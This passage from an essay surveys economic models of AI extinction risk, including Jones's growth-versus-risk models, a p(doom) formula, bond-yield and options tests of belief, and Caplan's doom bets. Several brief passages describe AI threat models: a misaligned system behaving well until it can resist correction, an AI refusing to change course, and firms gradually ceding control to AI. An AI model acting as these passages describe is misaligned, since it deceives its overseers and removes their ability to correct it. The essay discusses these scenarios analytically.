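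People worried about extinction also asked why they should have to prove anything, since nobody has a mathematical model showing that AI is safe. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while toymakers can usually sell a toy until someone shows that it's dangerous. The choice between these rules goes a long way toward deciding the argument. The objection is right as a point about evidence. Cowen's presumption in favor of going ahead is better understood as a political claim about who must justify the use of state power. He could defend it on political grounds, but those don't make extinction less likely.

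### Growth against a chance of extinction

Eleven days after the episode came out, Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, presented a model of AI and extinction in a talk for Markus' Academy (2023), an online lecture series at Princeton. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer every year but might kill them all.

Consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g while AI is in use. Jones sets g at 10 percent, about five times the American average over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a chance δ of ending humanity, given that humanity has survived until then. Economists call this chance a hazard rate. After T years, the chance that people are alive is e^(−δT), and if they are, they consume e^(gT) times what they did at the start. To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive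 at once, and that survivors then stay at their new standard of living forever.

One more year with the AI is then worth the risk as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from dying and the right side is the gain from growth. Jones starts from the usual American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with forty years to go. That is $250,000 for each year of life, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If the hazard rate is 1 percent, the expected loss is 6 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 percent. People should therefore switch the AI on.

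But v rises above 6 as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. They should switch the AI off when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which converts a person's consumption into a measure of well-being. The function curves because an extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and the parameter γ measures how sharply it curves. When γ is 1, the function is a logarithm and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

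Here is the calculation for both, counting today's consumption as 1:

- **Log utility (γ = 1).** The value of a year of life is v = 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which makes people about 55 times as rich as today. At 10 percent a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. The best policy accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.
- **Stronger curvature (γ = 2).** Now v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer, having taken a 4 percent chance of extinction.

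With γ at 3, they should stop after about two and a half years and a risk of 2 percent. The acceptable risk falls so far because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, for example, utility is 7 − 1/c, so an average American today is at 6 and no amount of money could take anyone past 7. People that close to the ceiling have little to gain from getting richer, so they should accept only a small risk of death for it.

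The hazard rate matters just as much. At 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 12 percent of consumption, which is more than the gain, so people should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. The time they should run it drops from forty years to zero at a hazard rate of about 1.7 percent. Jones says his two rates are "completely made up."

A second version of the model replaces the annual hazard rate with a single chance of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI. If they turn it down, the economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year. Jones solves for the largest one-time risk worth taking. He also considers an AI so productive that consumption immediately becomes infinite, and an AI that halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

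| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth is worth little in the model. When γ is 2, it would raise utility only from 6 to 7, which on its own would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, once future years are discounted, so the limit drops to one in fourteen. The model puts no ceiling on longer life. An extra century of life offsets a chance of dying directly, whereas extra money offsets it only through gains in utility that keep shrinking.

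The survey answers that Alexander quoted against Cowen, a median of 5 to 10 percent, start just above the 4.9 percent limit. Someone who accepts them and sets γ at 2 should refuse an AI that only brings fast growth, but accept one that also doubles the human lifespan. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether AI will cure diseases, which hardly came up in Cowen's exchange with his critics.

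Some of the results are hard to believe. If people barely discount the future, the limit on acceptable risk for an AI that brings infinite consumption and longer lives rises above 90 percent, even with γ at 3. In that example, Jones sets the discount rate so low that halving the death rate makes the future eleven times as valuable, which would justify ten chances in eleven of losing everything. Few people who care about future generations would accept that risk. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though he notes that many people feel otherwise. His model doesn't include the option of waiting for a safer AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that option. Its results, revised in August 2025 to correct an error in the code, include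 cases in which a pause is best.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's second paper on the subject, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that developers will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides. Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to limit a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 percent of them. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over ten or twenty years, that is 5 to 10 percent of income a year, if the money removes the danger.

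Much of the model concerns that last condition. Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent and arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and each further dollar does less than the one before. A sum equal to one year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that even if people not yet born are given no weight, the country should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for the decade, though this would lower the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If he counts future generations as equal in number to the people now alive, the recommended spending rises to 29.5 percent of output.

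Jones had guessed at most of the inputs, so he ran the calculation ten million times with values drawn at random, including risks anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in about a third of the runs. By his rule of thumb, spending isn't worthwhile when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate, the years available, and the value of the lives at stake as a fraction of a year's output. In his main case, which assumes a 1 percent risk, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. With a risk of 0.1 percent it would be 0.3. Spending stops being worthwhile when the risk falls below about one in three hundred.

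A doubter could more easily attack the estimate of how much the spending would reduce the danger. Nobody knows whether a trillion dollars of alignment research would halve it or barely reduce it, and if spending were five times less effective than Jones assumes, the right amount would again be zero. The pandemic is also an imperfect guide, since Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right response to it. But his argument doesn't rely on counting the trillions of future people that philosophers often include. Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

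### A formula for p(doom)

People who argue about AI often exchange a number they call p(doom), the probability that it ends in catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into parts. Jakub Growiec teaches in Warsaw and Klaus Prettner in Vienna, and they revised the paper in April 2026. They start from "transformative AI," which they define as AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people. Let p₁ be the chance that it arrives within some period, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its aims conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good aims cannot correct them when circumstances change. Then

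p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone who sets every probability at 50 percent gets 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent, three times the result of the simple four-step chain. The figure is higher because the last probability adds a second route to disaster. An AI that begins with the right aims may still go wrong later, for instance because it won't change course when its own activity starts to poison the environment. Growiec and Prettner label this case "Radically Agnostic." Cowen used nearly the same words for his own position, but he concluded that extinction was a distant possibility.

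Growiec and Prettner also explain why an AI takeover might happen without a rebellion. Firms that let AI make decisions would be faster and cheaper than firms that wait for a human manager, so the cautious ones would have to follow or lose their customers. If every company and army reasons that way, people lose control of the economy through a series of sensible choices. Cowen might recognize this as economics, but they make the argument in words, and their formula takes the probability of a takeover as a given number.

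In their model, unlike in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the danger can also come late. In one case, the hazard rate climbs as consumption grows, because growth has unforeseen side effects. Even a small hazard rate is eventually fatal if it never goes away. At a steady 0.2 percent a year, humanity could expect to last 500 years. They conclude that a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if some risk always remained. As in Jones's model, the case for refusing depends on a ceiling on utility. Without one, a rich enough future can outweigh the danger, though the planner would still pay heavily to reduce it.

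The people who decide whether to build AI may be less cautious than the planner. Growiec and Prettner note that several heads of AI companies have mentioned risks of 10 to 25 percent in interviews and kept building. These executives may be unusually willing to take risks, or may feel that competitors leave them no choice.

### Waiting to find out

Daron Acemoglu doubts that superintelligence is the main problem, but he helped produce one of the clearest economic arguments for going slowly. Cowen shared the working paper's abstract in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, also titled *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), models an economy whose industries can switch one by one from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if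 it does, some of the industries that adopted it won't be able to switch back.

They put the initial chance of disaster at 20 percent. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth between one and five times an industry's output, and that half of the adopters cannot switch back. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability from 20 percent to about 8, and 40 years lower it to about 3. The best course in the model is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to add others as the probability of disaster falls. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years.

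If the technology improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement favors slower adoption in this model because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more harm when people misuse it. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. The result depends on the damage being large. If an industry would still produce more than it destroyed, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

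The planner in this model has a linear utility function, which makes it indifferent to risk. It waits only to gain information, an option Jones's planner doesn't have. Private firms don't wait long enough, because they bear only part of the harm. They may even adopt the most dangerous uses first. For example, a social media company may profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing risky uses, or banning the new technology in the most dangerous industries until disaster becomes less likely.

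Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however many industries adopt AI. Cowen assumes the opposite when he argues that people make AI safe by using it, and if he is right, society might learn very little from forty years of holding back. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning by use could justify experiments in a few industries. For the extinction argument, I think their assumption that years without a disaster are evidence of safety is more doubtful. Years without a disaster from weak AI systems are little evidence that strong ones are safe, particularly if a badly aligned system would behave well until it was able to resist correction. The disasters they have in mind are also mostly ones such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment, after which people would still be around to change course.

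### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists had a similar dispute more than a decade earlier. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard published what he called a dismal theorem. He showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, so a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the worst cases can be badly wrong, however unlikely those cases are. Acemoglu and Lensman list his work among the studies of disaster that theirs builds on.

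The theorem is about probability distributions with fat tails, in which outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme. Suppose each step up in severity triples the harm. If each step is a tenth as likely as the last, the worst cases add almost nothing to the expected harm. If each step is half as likely as the last, it adds one and a half times as much expected harm as the step before, and the total grows without limit.

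Weitzman's tail was fat because scientists have to estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide from a limited record, which can't rule out very large responses. The less they know, the more weight extreme outcomes get in the model. Cowen took our inability to know the future as grounds for thinking extinction unlikely, whereas in Weitzman's model that kind of uncertainty is the reason to worry.

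William Nordhaus, who would later test for signs of an AI growth explosion, replied that the loss is infinite only under special assumptions, namely that the tail is fat enough and that the harm to each person grows without limit as consumption falls toward zero. People don't behave as if the harm were unlimited, or they would give up nearly everything to remove tiny risks. Weitzman himself capped the loss to get usable answers, and those answers depended heavily on the cap.

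With AI, extinction limits the possible loss. Jones gives death a utility of zero, so people can lose everything they have but no more, and the loss is finite. The argument then supports only the more modest point that a small probability isn't a reason to leave an outcome out of the calculation.

### What the models take as given

Cowen asked for a model of how the world would end, but these economists modeled how people should respond to the possibility. Each calculation needs a probability as an input. Jones made up his hazard rates in one paper and took 1 percent as a reasonable benchmark in the other. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the median answer from a survey about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. Growiec and Prettner declined to predict p(doom) at all. A reader who thinks there is no danger can set the probability to zero, and then no precaution is worth any money.

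The models met the part of Cowen's demand about scrutiny. Their assumptions are stated openly, and the *American Economic Review: Insights* published both *Regulating Transformative Technologies* and *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the final version of the model from the Princeton lecture. They didn't meet the part about data, and it's not clear that anyone could. Epidemiologists can check a model against past outbreaks, but there are no past superintelligences to check against. Nuclear war may be a closer comparison than COVID. Physicists can calculate what a warhead does to a city, but nobody can calculate the chance that a government will launch one, so officials rely on war games and expert judgment. Economists could still get closer to what Cowen wanted by modeling AI companies, AI systems and regulators that each pursue their own interests, and working out when the AI systems would end up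 in control.

In the meantime, the existing models can turn an estimate of the risk into a specific policy. Suppose the one-time risk is 1 percent and γ is 2. Then going ahead is the better choice in Jones's first paper, since the risk is below the limit of 4.9 percent, and the best policy in his second is to spend about a sixth of national output every year on making AI safer. That is roughly Cowen's own policy of building AI and funding alignment, but with a budget vastly larger than his grants. If the risk is 10 percent, people should leave the technology alone unless it will also greatly lengthen their lives. If it is 0.1 percent, they should go ahead and spend nothing on safety.

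## Market prices and bets as tests of belief in doom

All of those calculations start from a guessed probability of extinction. Cowen thinks financial markets offer a better guide, because investors lose money when they are wrong. He finds that people who say they fear AI hold ordinary portfolios, and infers that they don't quite believe what they say. He also sees no sign of fear in asset prices, which he takes as evidence that their warnings are probably false. The two inferences need separate evidence, because people often sincerely believe false things and often fail to act on true beliefs.

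### The challenge to buy puts

In *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, an October 2024 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked why people who expect disaster aren't "short the market." Being short means holding something that gains value when share prices fall, most simply a put option. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and an investor pays a small fee for a one-year put at 70. She loses the fee if the index stays above 70, but the put pays her 30 if the index falls to 40. Traders call a put set this far below the current price "out of the money," and it is cheap because it rarely pays.

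Cowen praised effective altruists for mastering subjects from mosquito nets to asteroid risk, but said he had never met one who understood finance as well. When he asked about shorting the market, he got replies he called "first-order wrong" and meant only to dispose of the question. He lists ten of these replies. Some people asked why they should have to gamble, or said that they didn't know how to short a market or didn't own shares anyway. Others said they had already made money on Nvidia, the chipmaker, or expected to make more by holding it than by betting against the market. Someone asked whether the stock market had predicted Hitler. Others said that nobody knows when the end will come, that a deceptive AI would give no warning, that money is useless to the dead, and that if the world survives, life will be wonderful.

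In the list, Cowen answered only the first of these replies, saying that a put is a hedge, not a gamble, for someone who expects disaster. He left the rest for readers to answer and suggested they ask a chatbot. Several of the replies are weak. Anyone can learn to buy a put, and a profit on Nvidia shows that AI companies wanted a lot of chips, not that their products will kill anyone. But Cowen allowed that there might be better defenses than these quick replies, and the replies about timing and money becoming useless turned out to have some.

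### Boom first, then doom

In August 2026 the science journalist Tom Chivers gave the main defense for not betting against shares, in a passage Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. Chivers thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, so the bet would be a terrible idea. He also sees a real chance that AI kills everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless.

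Cowen replied that a person can hold shares and still buy puts far out of the money. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year, without borrowing, and treating the money as a mistaken insurance purchase if nothing happens. He expected many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, to include moments of great alarm when the puts would pay off before everyone dies. He wrote that only shorts "reveal your true soul," and he wasn't impressed by people who pointed to the AI shares they owned, because someone who is totally wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on shares.

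Yglesias answered in September that Cowen had misidentified the other side of the trade. Friends who worried about AI had told him to buy Nvidia or to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in its stock. Some recommended out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which, unlike Cowen's puts, pay off if the market rises sharply. He argued that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is "it's all a bubble." But he found it a little embarrassing for people with that worry that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

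The table shows what a yearly purchase of puts would do for its holder in different futures.

| What happens | Share prices | What the holder gets from the puts |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings a boom and people stay in control | Rise | Nothing |
| AI brings a boom, then kills everyone without warning | Rise | Nothing |
| AI causes visible disasters, and extinction follows some years later | Fall | A large payment and a few years to use it |
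| AI causes visible disasters, and governments stop it in time | Fall | A large payment and a long life |
| AI disappoints and the bubble bursts | Fall | A large payment, for being wrong about AI |

Chivers has the first two rows in mind, and Cowen has the third and fourth. The last row is a problem for Cowen's test because someone who thinks AI is a fad has an excellent reason to own puts, so owning them is poor evidence of a belief in doom. AI shares are also not always the easy bet he describes. He had written in The Free Press about Situational Awareness, an AI-oriented hedge fund that lost $35 billion in two weeks that July.

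The likelihood of the middle rows depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts for years, disasters may well frighten investors while exchanges still function and money still buys things. If it lasts for days, there may be no time to collect. Even a slow loss of control need not lower share prices. For example, profits could rise throughout the takeover by cost-cutting firms that Growiec and Prettner describe.

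In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, also from October 2024, Cowen argued that people who expect sudden extinction are predicting that their own ideas will never spread. If markets won't fall even partly in advance, he reasoned, then no future event or argument will persuade even a few more investors. He took this as a sign of a weak argument. But his reasoning assumes that an investor who is persuaded will sell. The people Yglesias describes were persuaded long ago and bought shares, and more converts like them would push prices up. YouGov's polls also suggest that concern has spread, at least among liberals.

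### What the hedge would cost

Someone who accepts that the middle rows are likely still has to pay for the puts. Exchanges list puts on share indexes for only a few years ahead, and the cheap ones usually run for a year or less, so a person who fears a disaster sometime in the next two decades has to keep buying new ones. At $5,000 a year, the puts would cost $50,000 over ten years without a disaster, or about $63,000 counting the 5 percent a year the money could have earned elsewhere.

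Suppose she thinks there is a 2 percent chance each year of an AI disaster that wrecks share prices but leaves the exchanges working. To break even on average, her $5,000 of puts would have to pay $250,000 in the year of the disaster, or fifty times their price. At 5 percent, twenty times their price would be enough. Puts far out of the money occasionally pay that much, but the crash must be deep and come before they expire, and the sellers must be able to pay in the middle of the disaster. She might accept worse odds, since people buy fire insurance knowing that the insurer profits on average.

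A person with savings who expects a gradual takeoff full of accidents probably should own some protection against a crash, as Cowen advises. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, expects a boom first and has a modest salary can consistently decline. Cowen suspects that people who don't buy puts know, deep down, that AI "really won't be that bad after all." Like most economists, he trusts what people do over what they say, but buying puts is only one way to act on a belief. Jacob Tsimerman's decision to leave mathematical research shows belief through a much greater sacrifice than buying $5,000 of options.

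### The interest-rate test

Cowen drew his second inference from prices. He wrote in 2024 that once people consider shorting the market, they begin to see prices as a "testing referendum" on predictions of doom, and that prices offer those predictions no support. Share prices are a poor test, because the hope of a boom raises them while the fear of extinction lowers them. Interest rates are a better one, because both prospects push them in the same direction, as three young economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?*, a Marginal Revolution post, introduced the three as favorite thinkers of its author.

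Their reasoning starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be very rich in ten years has little reason to put money aside now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. In both cases people save less and want to borrow more, so lenders can charge more. The real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation, therefore rises. Economists have a standard formula for this, the Ramsey rule. With the symbols from Jones's model, it reads

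r = ρ + γg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much extra people want each year for waiting), g is the growth rate of consumption, γ is the curvature of the utility function and δ is the yearly hazard rate of extinction. Chow and colleagues count δ as part of ρ, but the sum is the same.

If impatience is 1 percent, the curvature of utility is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the real interest rate is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 percent. Adding a 3 percent yearly chance of extinction raises it to 6 percent. Suppose a lender would normally accept $103 next year for $100 today. If there is a 3 percent chance that nobody will be alive to repay or be repaid, she wants about $106 instead, because 97 percent of $106 is about $103.

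A boom has a larger effect on real interest rates. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent growth, the formula gives a real rate of 31 percent. Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. In late 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of minus 2.4 percent, which meant buyers accepted a loss of purchasing power over the bond's term.

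Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Investors might be right that transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years. Or they might be badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting on rising rates, with "easily $1 trillion" to be made in the market for US government bonds alone. Chow and colleagues relied on the efficient-market hypothesis, which formalizes economists' trust in prices. Its reasoning is that anyone who spots a mistake can profit by trading against it until it disappears. But they presented their result as one consideration among several.

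### Whether investors would correct the mistake

The theory works less well for extinction than for commodities such as orange juice. A trader who is sure that humanity will die out in 2040 can bet against 30-year bonds, but she gains only if other investors come to share her view while she still has time to spend the money. If they never do, she pays to keep the bet open and never profits. A trader who foresees an economic boom will collect, but the money will matter less to her because she will already be rich. Because the reward for being right is so small, few people have a reason to spend years working out the probability and trading on it. A low interest rate may therefore mean only that hardly anyone has considered the question.

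Investors can also be slow to price in a disaster that everyone has heard about. American shares reached a record high on February 19, 2020, four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then lost a third of their value in five weeks. That delay is evidence against using prices to forecast such unusual events. It also supports Cowen's advice about puts, since anyone who bought them that January profited within two months.

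In February 2026, an essay by the research firm Citrini imagined AI wiping out white-collar jobs by 2028, and share prices fell as it went viral. Halperin drew a more flattering lesson about investors from this on a podcast recorded at the end of March, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thought the fall showed how far ahead they look. But the essay contained no new facts, and he thought its economics didn't hold together. If such a story can move the market, investors probably hadn't thought much about its subject before.

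### How well the formula fits the evidence

The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (November 2023), tests the formula's two halves separately. For growth, they find that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also use surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real rate about 0.6 points higher.

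That relationship is clear but loose. Differences in expected growth account for about a quarter of the variation in those rates, and when Chow and colleagues look at changes over time instead of levels, the share drops to a tenth or less. They concede that many other things move interest rates, but argue that growth of 30 percent would outweigh them all. That is reasonable, though no country in the data has come close to growing that fast.

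The evidence on extinction is much thinner, because no one has a record of how its risk changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals instead. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In both cases, people planned less for the future when they expected to die sooner. But they knew others would outlive them, so their choices are weak evidence of how a whole economy would behave if everyone expected to die.

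The Cold War ought to be the best test, but the forum post and the paper describe it differently. According to the post, people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, as the formula requires. The paper reports that they saved more, though its comparison of 19 rich countries suggests the opposite. In any case, most people would survive most imaginable nuclear wars, and people who expect to live through a disaster have a reason to save. Likewise, if investors feared an AI catastrophe that left them alive but poor, real rates would fall.

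The formula has exceptions even in theory. If people care only about being richer than their neighbors, a boom that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less, and the same holds if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying. The economist Caleb Maresca raises a more serious objection in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). His model lets people differ in what they own, and in its main case growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca had earlier found, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), that a race to build up wealth before AI arrives could raise rates even if nobody feared extinction.

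### Real rates in 2026 and how much risk they leave room for

Chow and colleagues have kept revising the paper, which Halperin now calls "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates." Real interest rates have changed more than the paper's argument. On August 20, 2026, the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The yield had been 3.05 percent in mid-July. The record is 4.40 percent, from the first few years after these bonds appeared in 1998, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026).

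Someone who bet on rising rates when the forum post appeared would probably have made money, but not because investors had come to fear AI. Tipswatch attributes the 2026 rise mostly to an inflation shock. Spending on AI may also have contributed. Halperin noted that technology companies were borrowing huge sums to build data centers, including about $27 billion in a single Meta bond issue, and that this had probably already pushed rates up.

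A real rate of 3 percent rules out less than it might seem to. The formula uses the risk per year, and even an alarming total is small when it is spread over three decades. If the risk is the same every year, a total chance of extinction P over T years adds −ln(1 − P)/T to the interest rate:

| Total chance of extinction | Added to the 10-year rate, if the risk falls within 10 years | Added to the 30-year rate, if it is spread over 30 years |
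|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 33% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

If every investor believed the 10 percent chance of doom that many AI researchers give, and spread that risk over 30 years, the 30-year interest rate would rise by about a third of a percentage point. The rate rose more than four times that much between March and December 2022, for ordinary reasons. The effect of Scott Alexander's 33 percent estimate would be easier to detect, but only by someone who knew what the rate would have been without it.

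Nobody knows accurately what the interest rate would be without a risk of extinction, and a small disagreement about future growth can greatly change the implied risk. With impatience at 1 percent, curvature at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the formula gives 3 percent with no danger, which is almost exactly the rate in August. With growth at 1 percent, it gives 2 percent, and the remaining percentage point would correspond to a 25 percent chance of extinction over 30 years.

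Even a correct reading of bond prices could not distinguish extinction from paradise, which the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi call "doom" and "bliss" in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). A bond is worthless to its owner if everyone is dead or if everyone already has all they could want, so both outcomes affect its price in the same way. The 25 percent in the last example could therefore be entirely bliss.

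A low real interest rate is good evidence that investors as a group don't expect growth of 30 percent, or a very high risk of extinction, within the next decade. Halperin makes about the same claim for growth. He told his host that that morning's rates of 2.75 percent ruled out explosive growth soon, but that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect. Cowen had claimed more when he wrote that prices offered no support for any of the predictions of doom. Prices are evidence against the view that everyone will probably be dead by 2030, unless investors haven't thought about it. They are almost no evidence against a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction over a generation.

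### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi look at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, because the level of rates depends on so much else. The latest version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, from July 2026, covers 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term government bonds fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. Yields should have risen if investors thought the releases made either doom or bliss more likely. The falls were concentrated around the releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

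In a simple version of the Ramsey rule, the average release lowered either investors' expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.1 points. Taken literally, thirty releases would have lowered that estimate by about 3 points, so investors must have started with a high estimate or raised it again between releases. Andrews and Farboodi call the effects large and the model restrictive. They suggest that yields could also fall while investors expect more growth if the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save most of their income and buy bonds, or if AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer.

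Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rise after releases of models that anyone can download and fall after releases of models whose weights companies keep private. It is hard to explain both movements with a single story about growth or extinction.

Marginal Revolution shared an earlier version of the paper in September 2025 and answered the question in its title with one word, "No." Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors take transformative AI seriously, because the price of government debt moves when a chatbot is released. The evidence is consistent with both answers, since investors respond to AI, but on the standard formula they respond as if each new model made an extreme outcome less likely.

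### Caplan's bets

Bryan Caplan prefers to test individuals' belief in doom by betting with them. A pessimist could not collect winnings after the end of the world, so in the bets Caplan describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money before the predicted end and pays back more if the world survives. Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017 and another on the same terms with Greg Colburn in 2026. He gave Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. The world counts as surviving if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth."

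Financially, each bet is a loan that the borrower repays only if humanity survives. Let p be the chance of doom before the deadline, r the real interest rate and T the number of years. The pessimist breaks even when the money received now equals the expected value today of paying back double:

1 = 2(1 − p)/(1 + r)^T, or p = 1 − (1 + r)^T/2.

At a real rate of 2 percent, the break-even probability of doom is about 37 percent for Yudkowsky's twelve-year bet and 46 percent for Colburn's four-year bet. A pessimist should accept only if he thinks doom is more likely than that, and an optimist should offer the bet only if he thinks it is less likely. Caplan scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, so both look like good bets to him, and the second looks better because he doubles his money in a third of the time. He adds that pessimists should find it even easier to foresee his defeat in 2026 than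 in 2017, since AI has advanced much faster than most people expected.

The high break-even points explain why Caplan has found so few takers. Alexander's 33 percent is too low to make either bet worth taking, even if all the danger fell before 2030. Colburn is in effect borrowing at a real rate of 19 percent a year, about the rate on a credit card, while Yudkowsky borrowed at 6 percent. For a person who sees a 10 percent chance of doom within four years, a fair repayment on $250 would be about $300. If Caplan offered that, a refusal would reveal more about what the person believes.

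Caplan also says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. A 10 percent chance of doom over four years is a hazard rate of about 2.6 percent a year. Under the Ramsey rule, with impatience at 1 percent and growth at 2 percent, someone who believes this should borrow only at real rates below 5.6 percent, and few banks offer personal loans at such rates. For someone who sees a 90 percent chance over four years, the limit is about 60 percent, and Caplan's question is fair. Even that person might prefer to stay solvent and spend the remaining time trying to prevent the disaster.

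The bets also have practical problems. A pessimist gains only by spending the money before the end, but a careful one will set some aside in case he has to repay, and so gain very little. The optimist has to trust someone who expects never to repay. Stakes of a few hundred dollars limit these problems, but they also make the bet mostly a public gesture. Caplan's definition also covers only part of existential risk, since he would win if AI took permanent control and left a few thousand people alive on reservations.

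Bets on earlier events avoid most of the problems with betting on extinction itself. Two people could bet on whether the United States and China will sign a verified agreement to limit AI by 2030, or on whether an AI system will cause a certain number of deaths. Whoever won could still use the money, and the bets could settle while the argument was still going on. But these bets test belief in extinction less directly, because people who agree about that risk can disagree about diplomacy.

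Caplan's own bets can have a winner only if he is right, so anyone who survives to check his record will find no losses. A Caplan win in 2030 would be moderate evidence against Colburn's side. Someone who began with even odds between no danger and a 60 percent chance of doom before the deadline should then raise the probability of no danger from 50 to 71 percent. If the alternative were a 10 percent chance of doom, that probability would rise only to 53 percent.

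## Daron Acemoglu on superintelligence, from 2021 to the agent incidents of 2026

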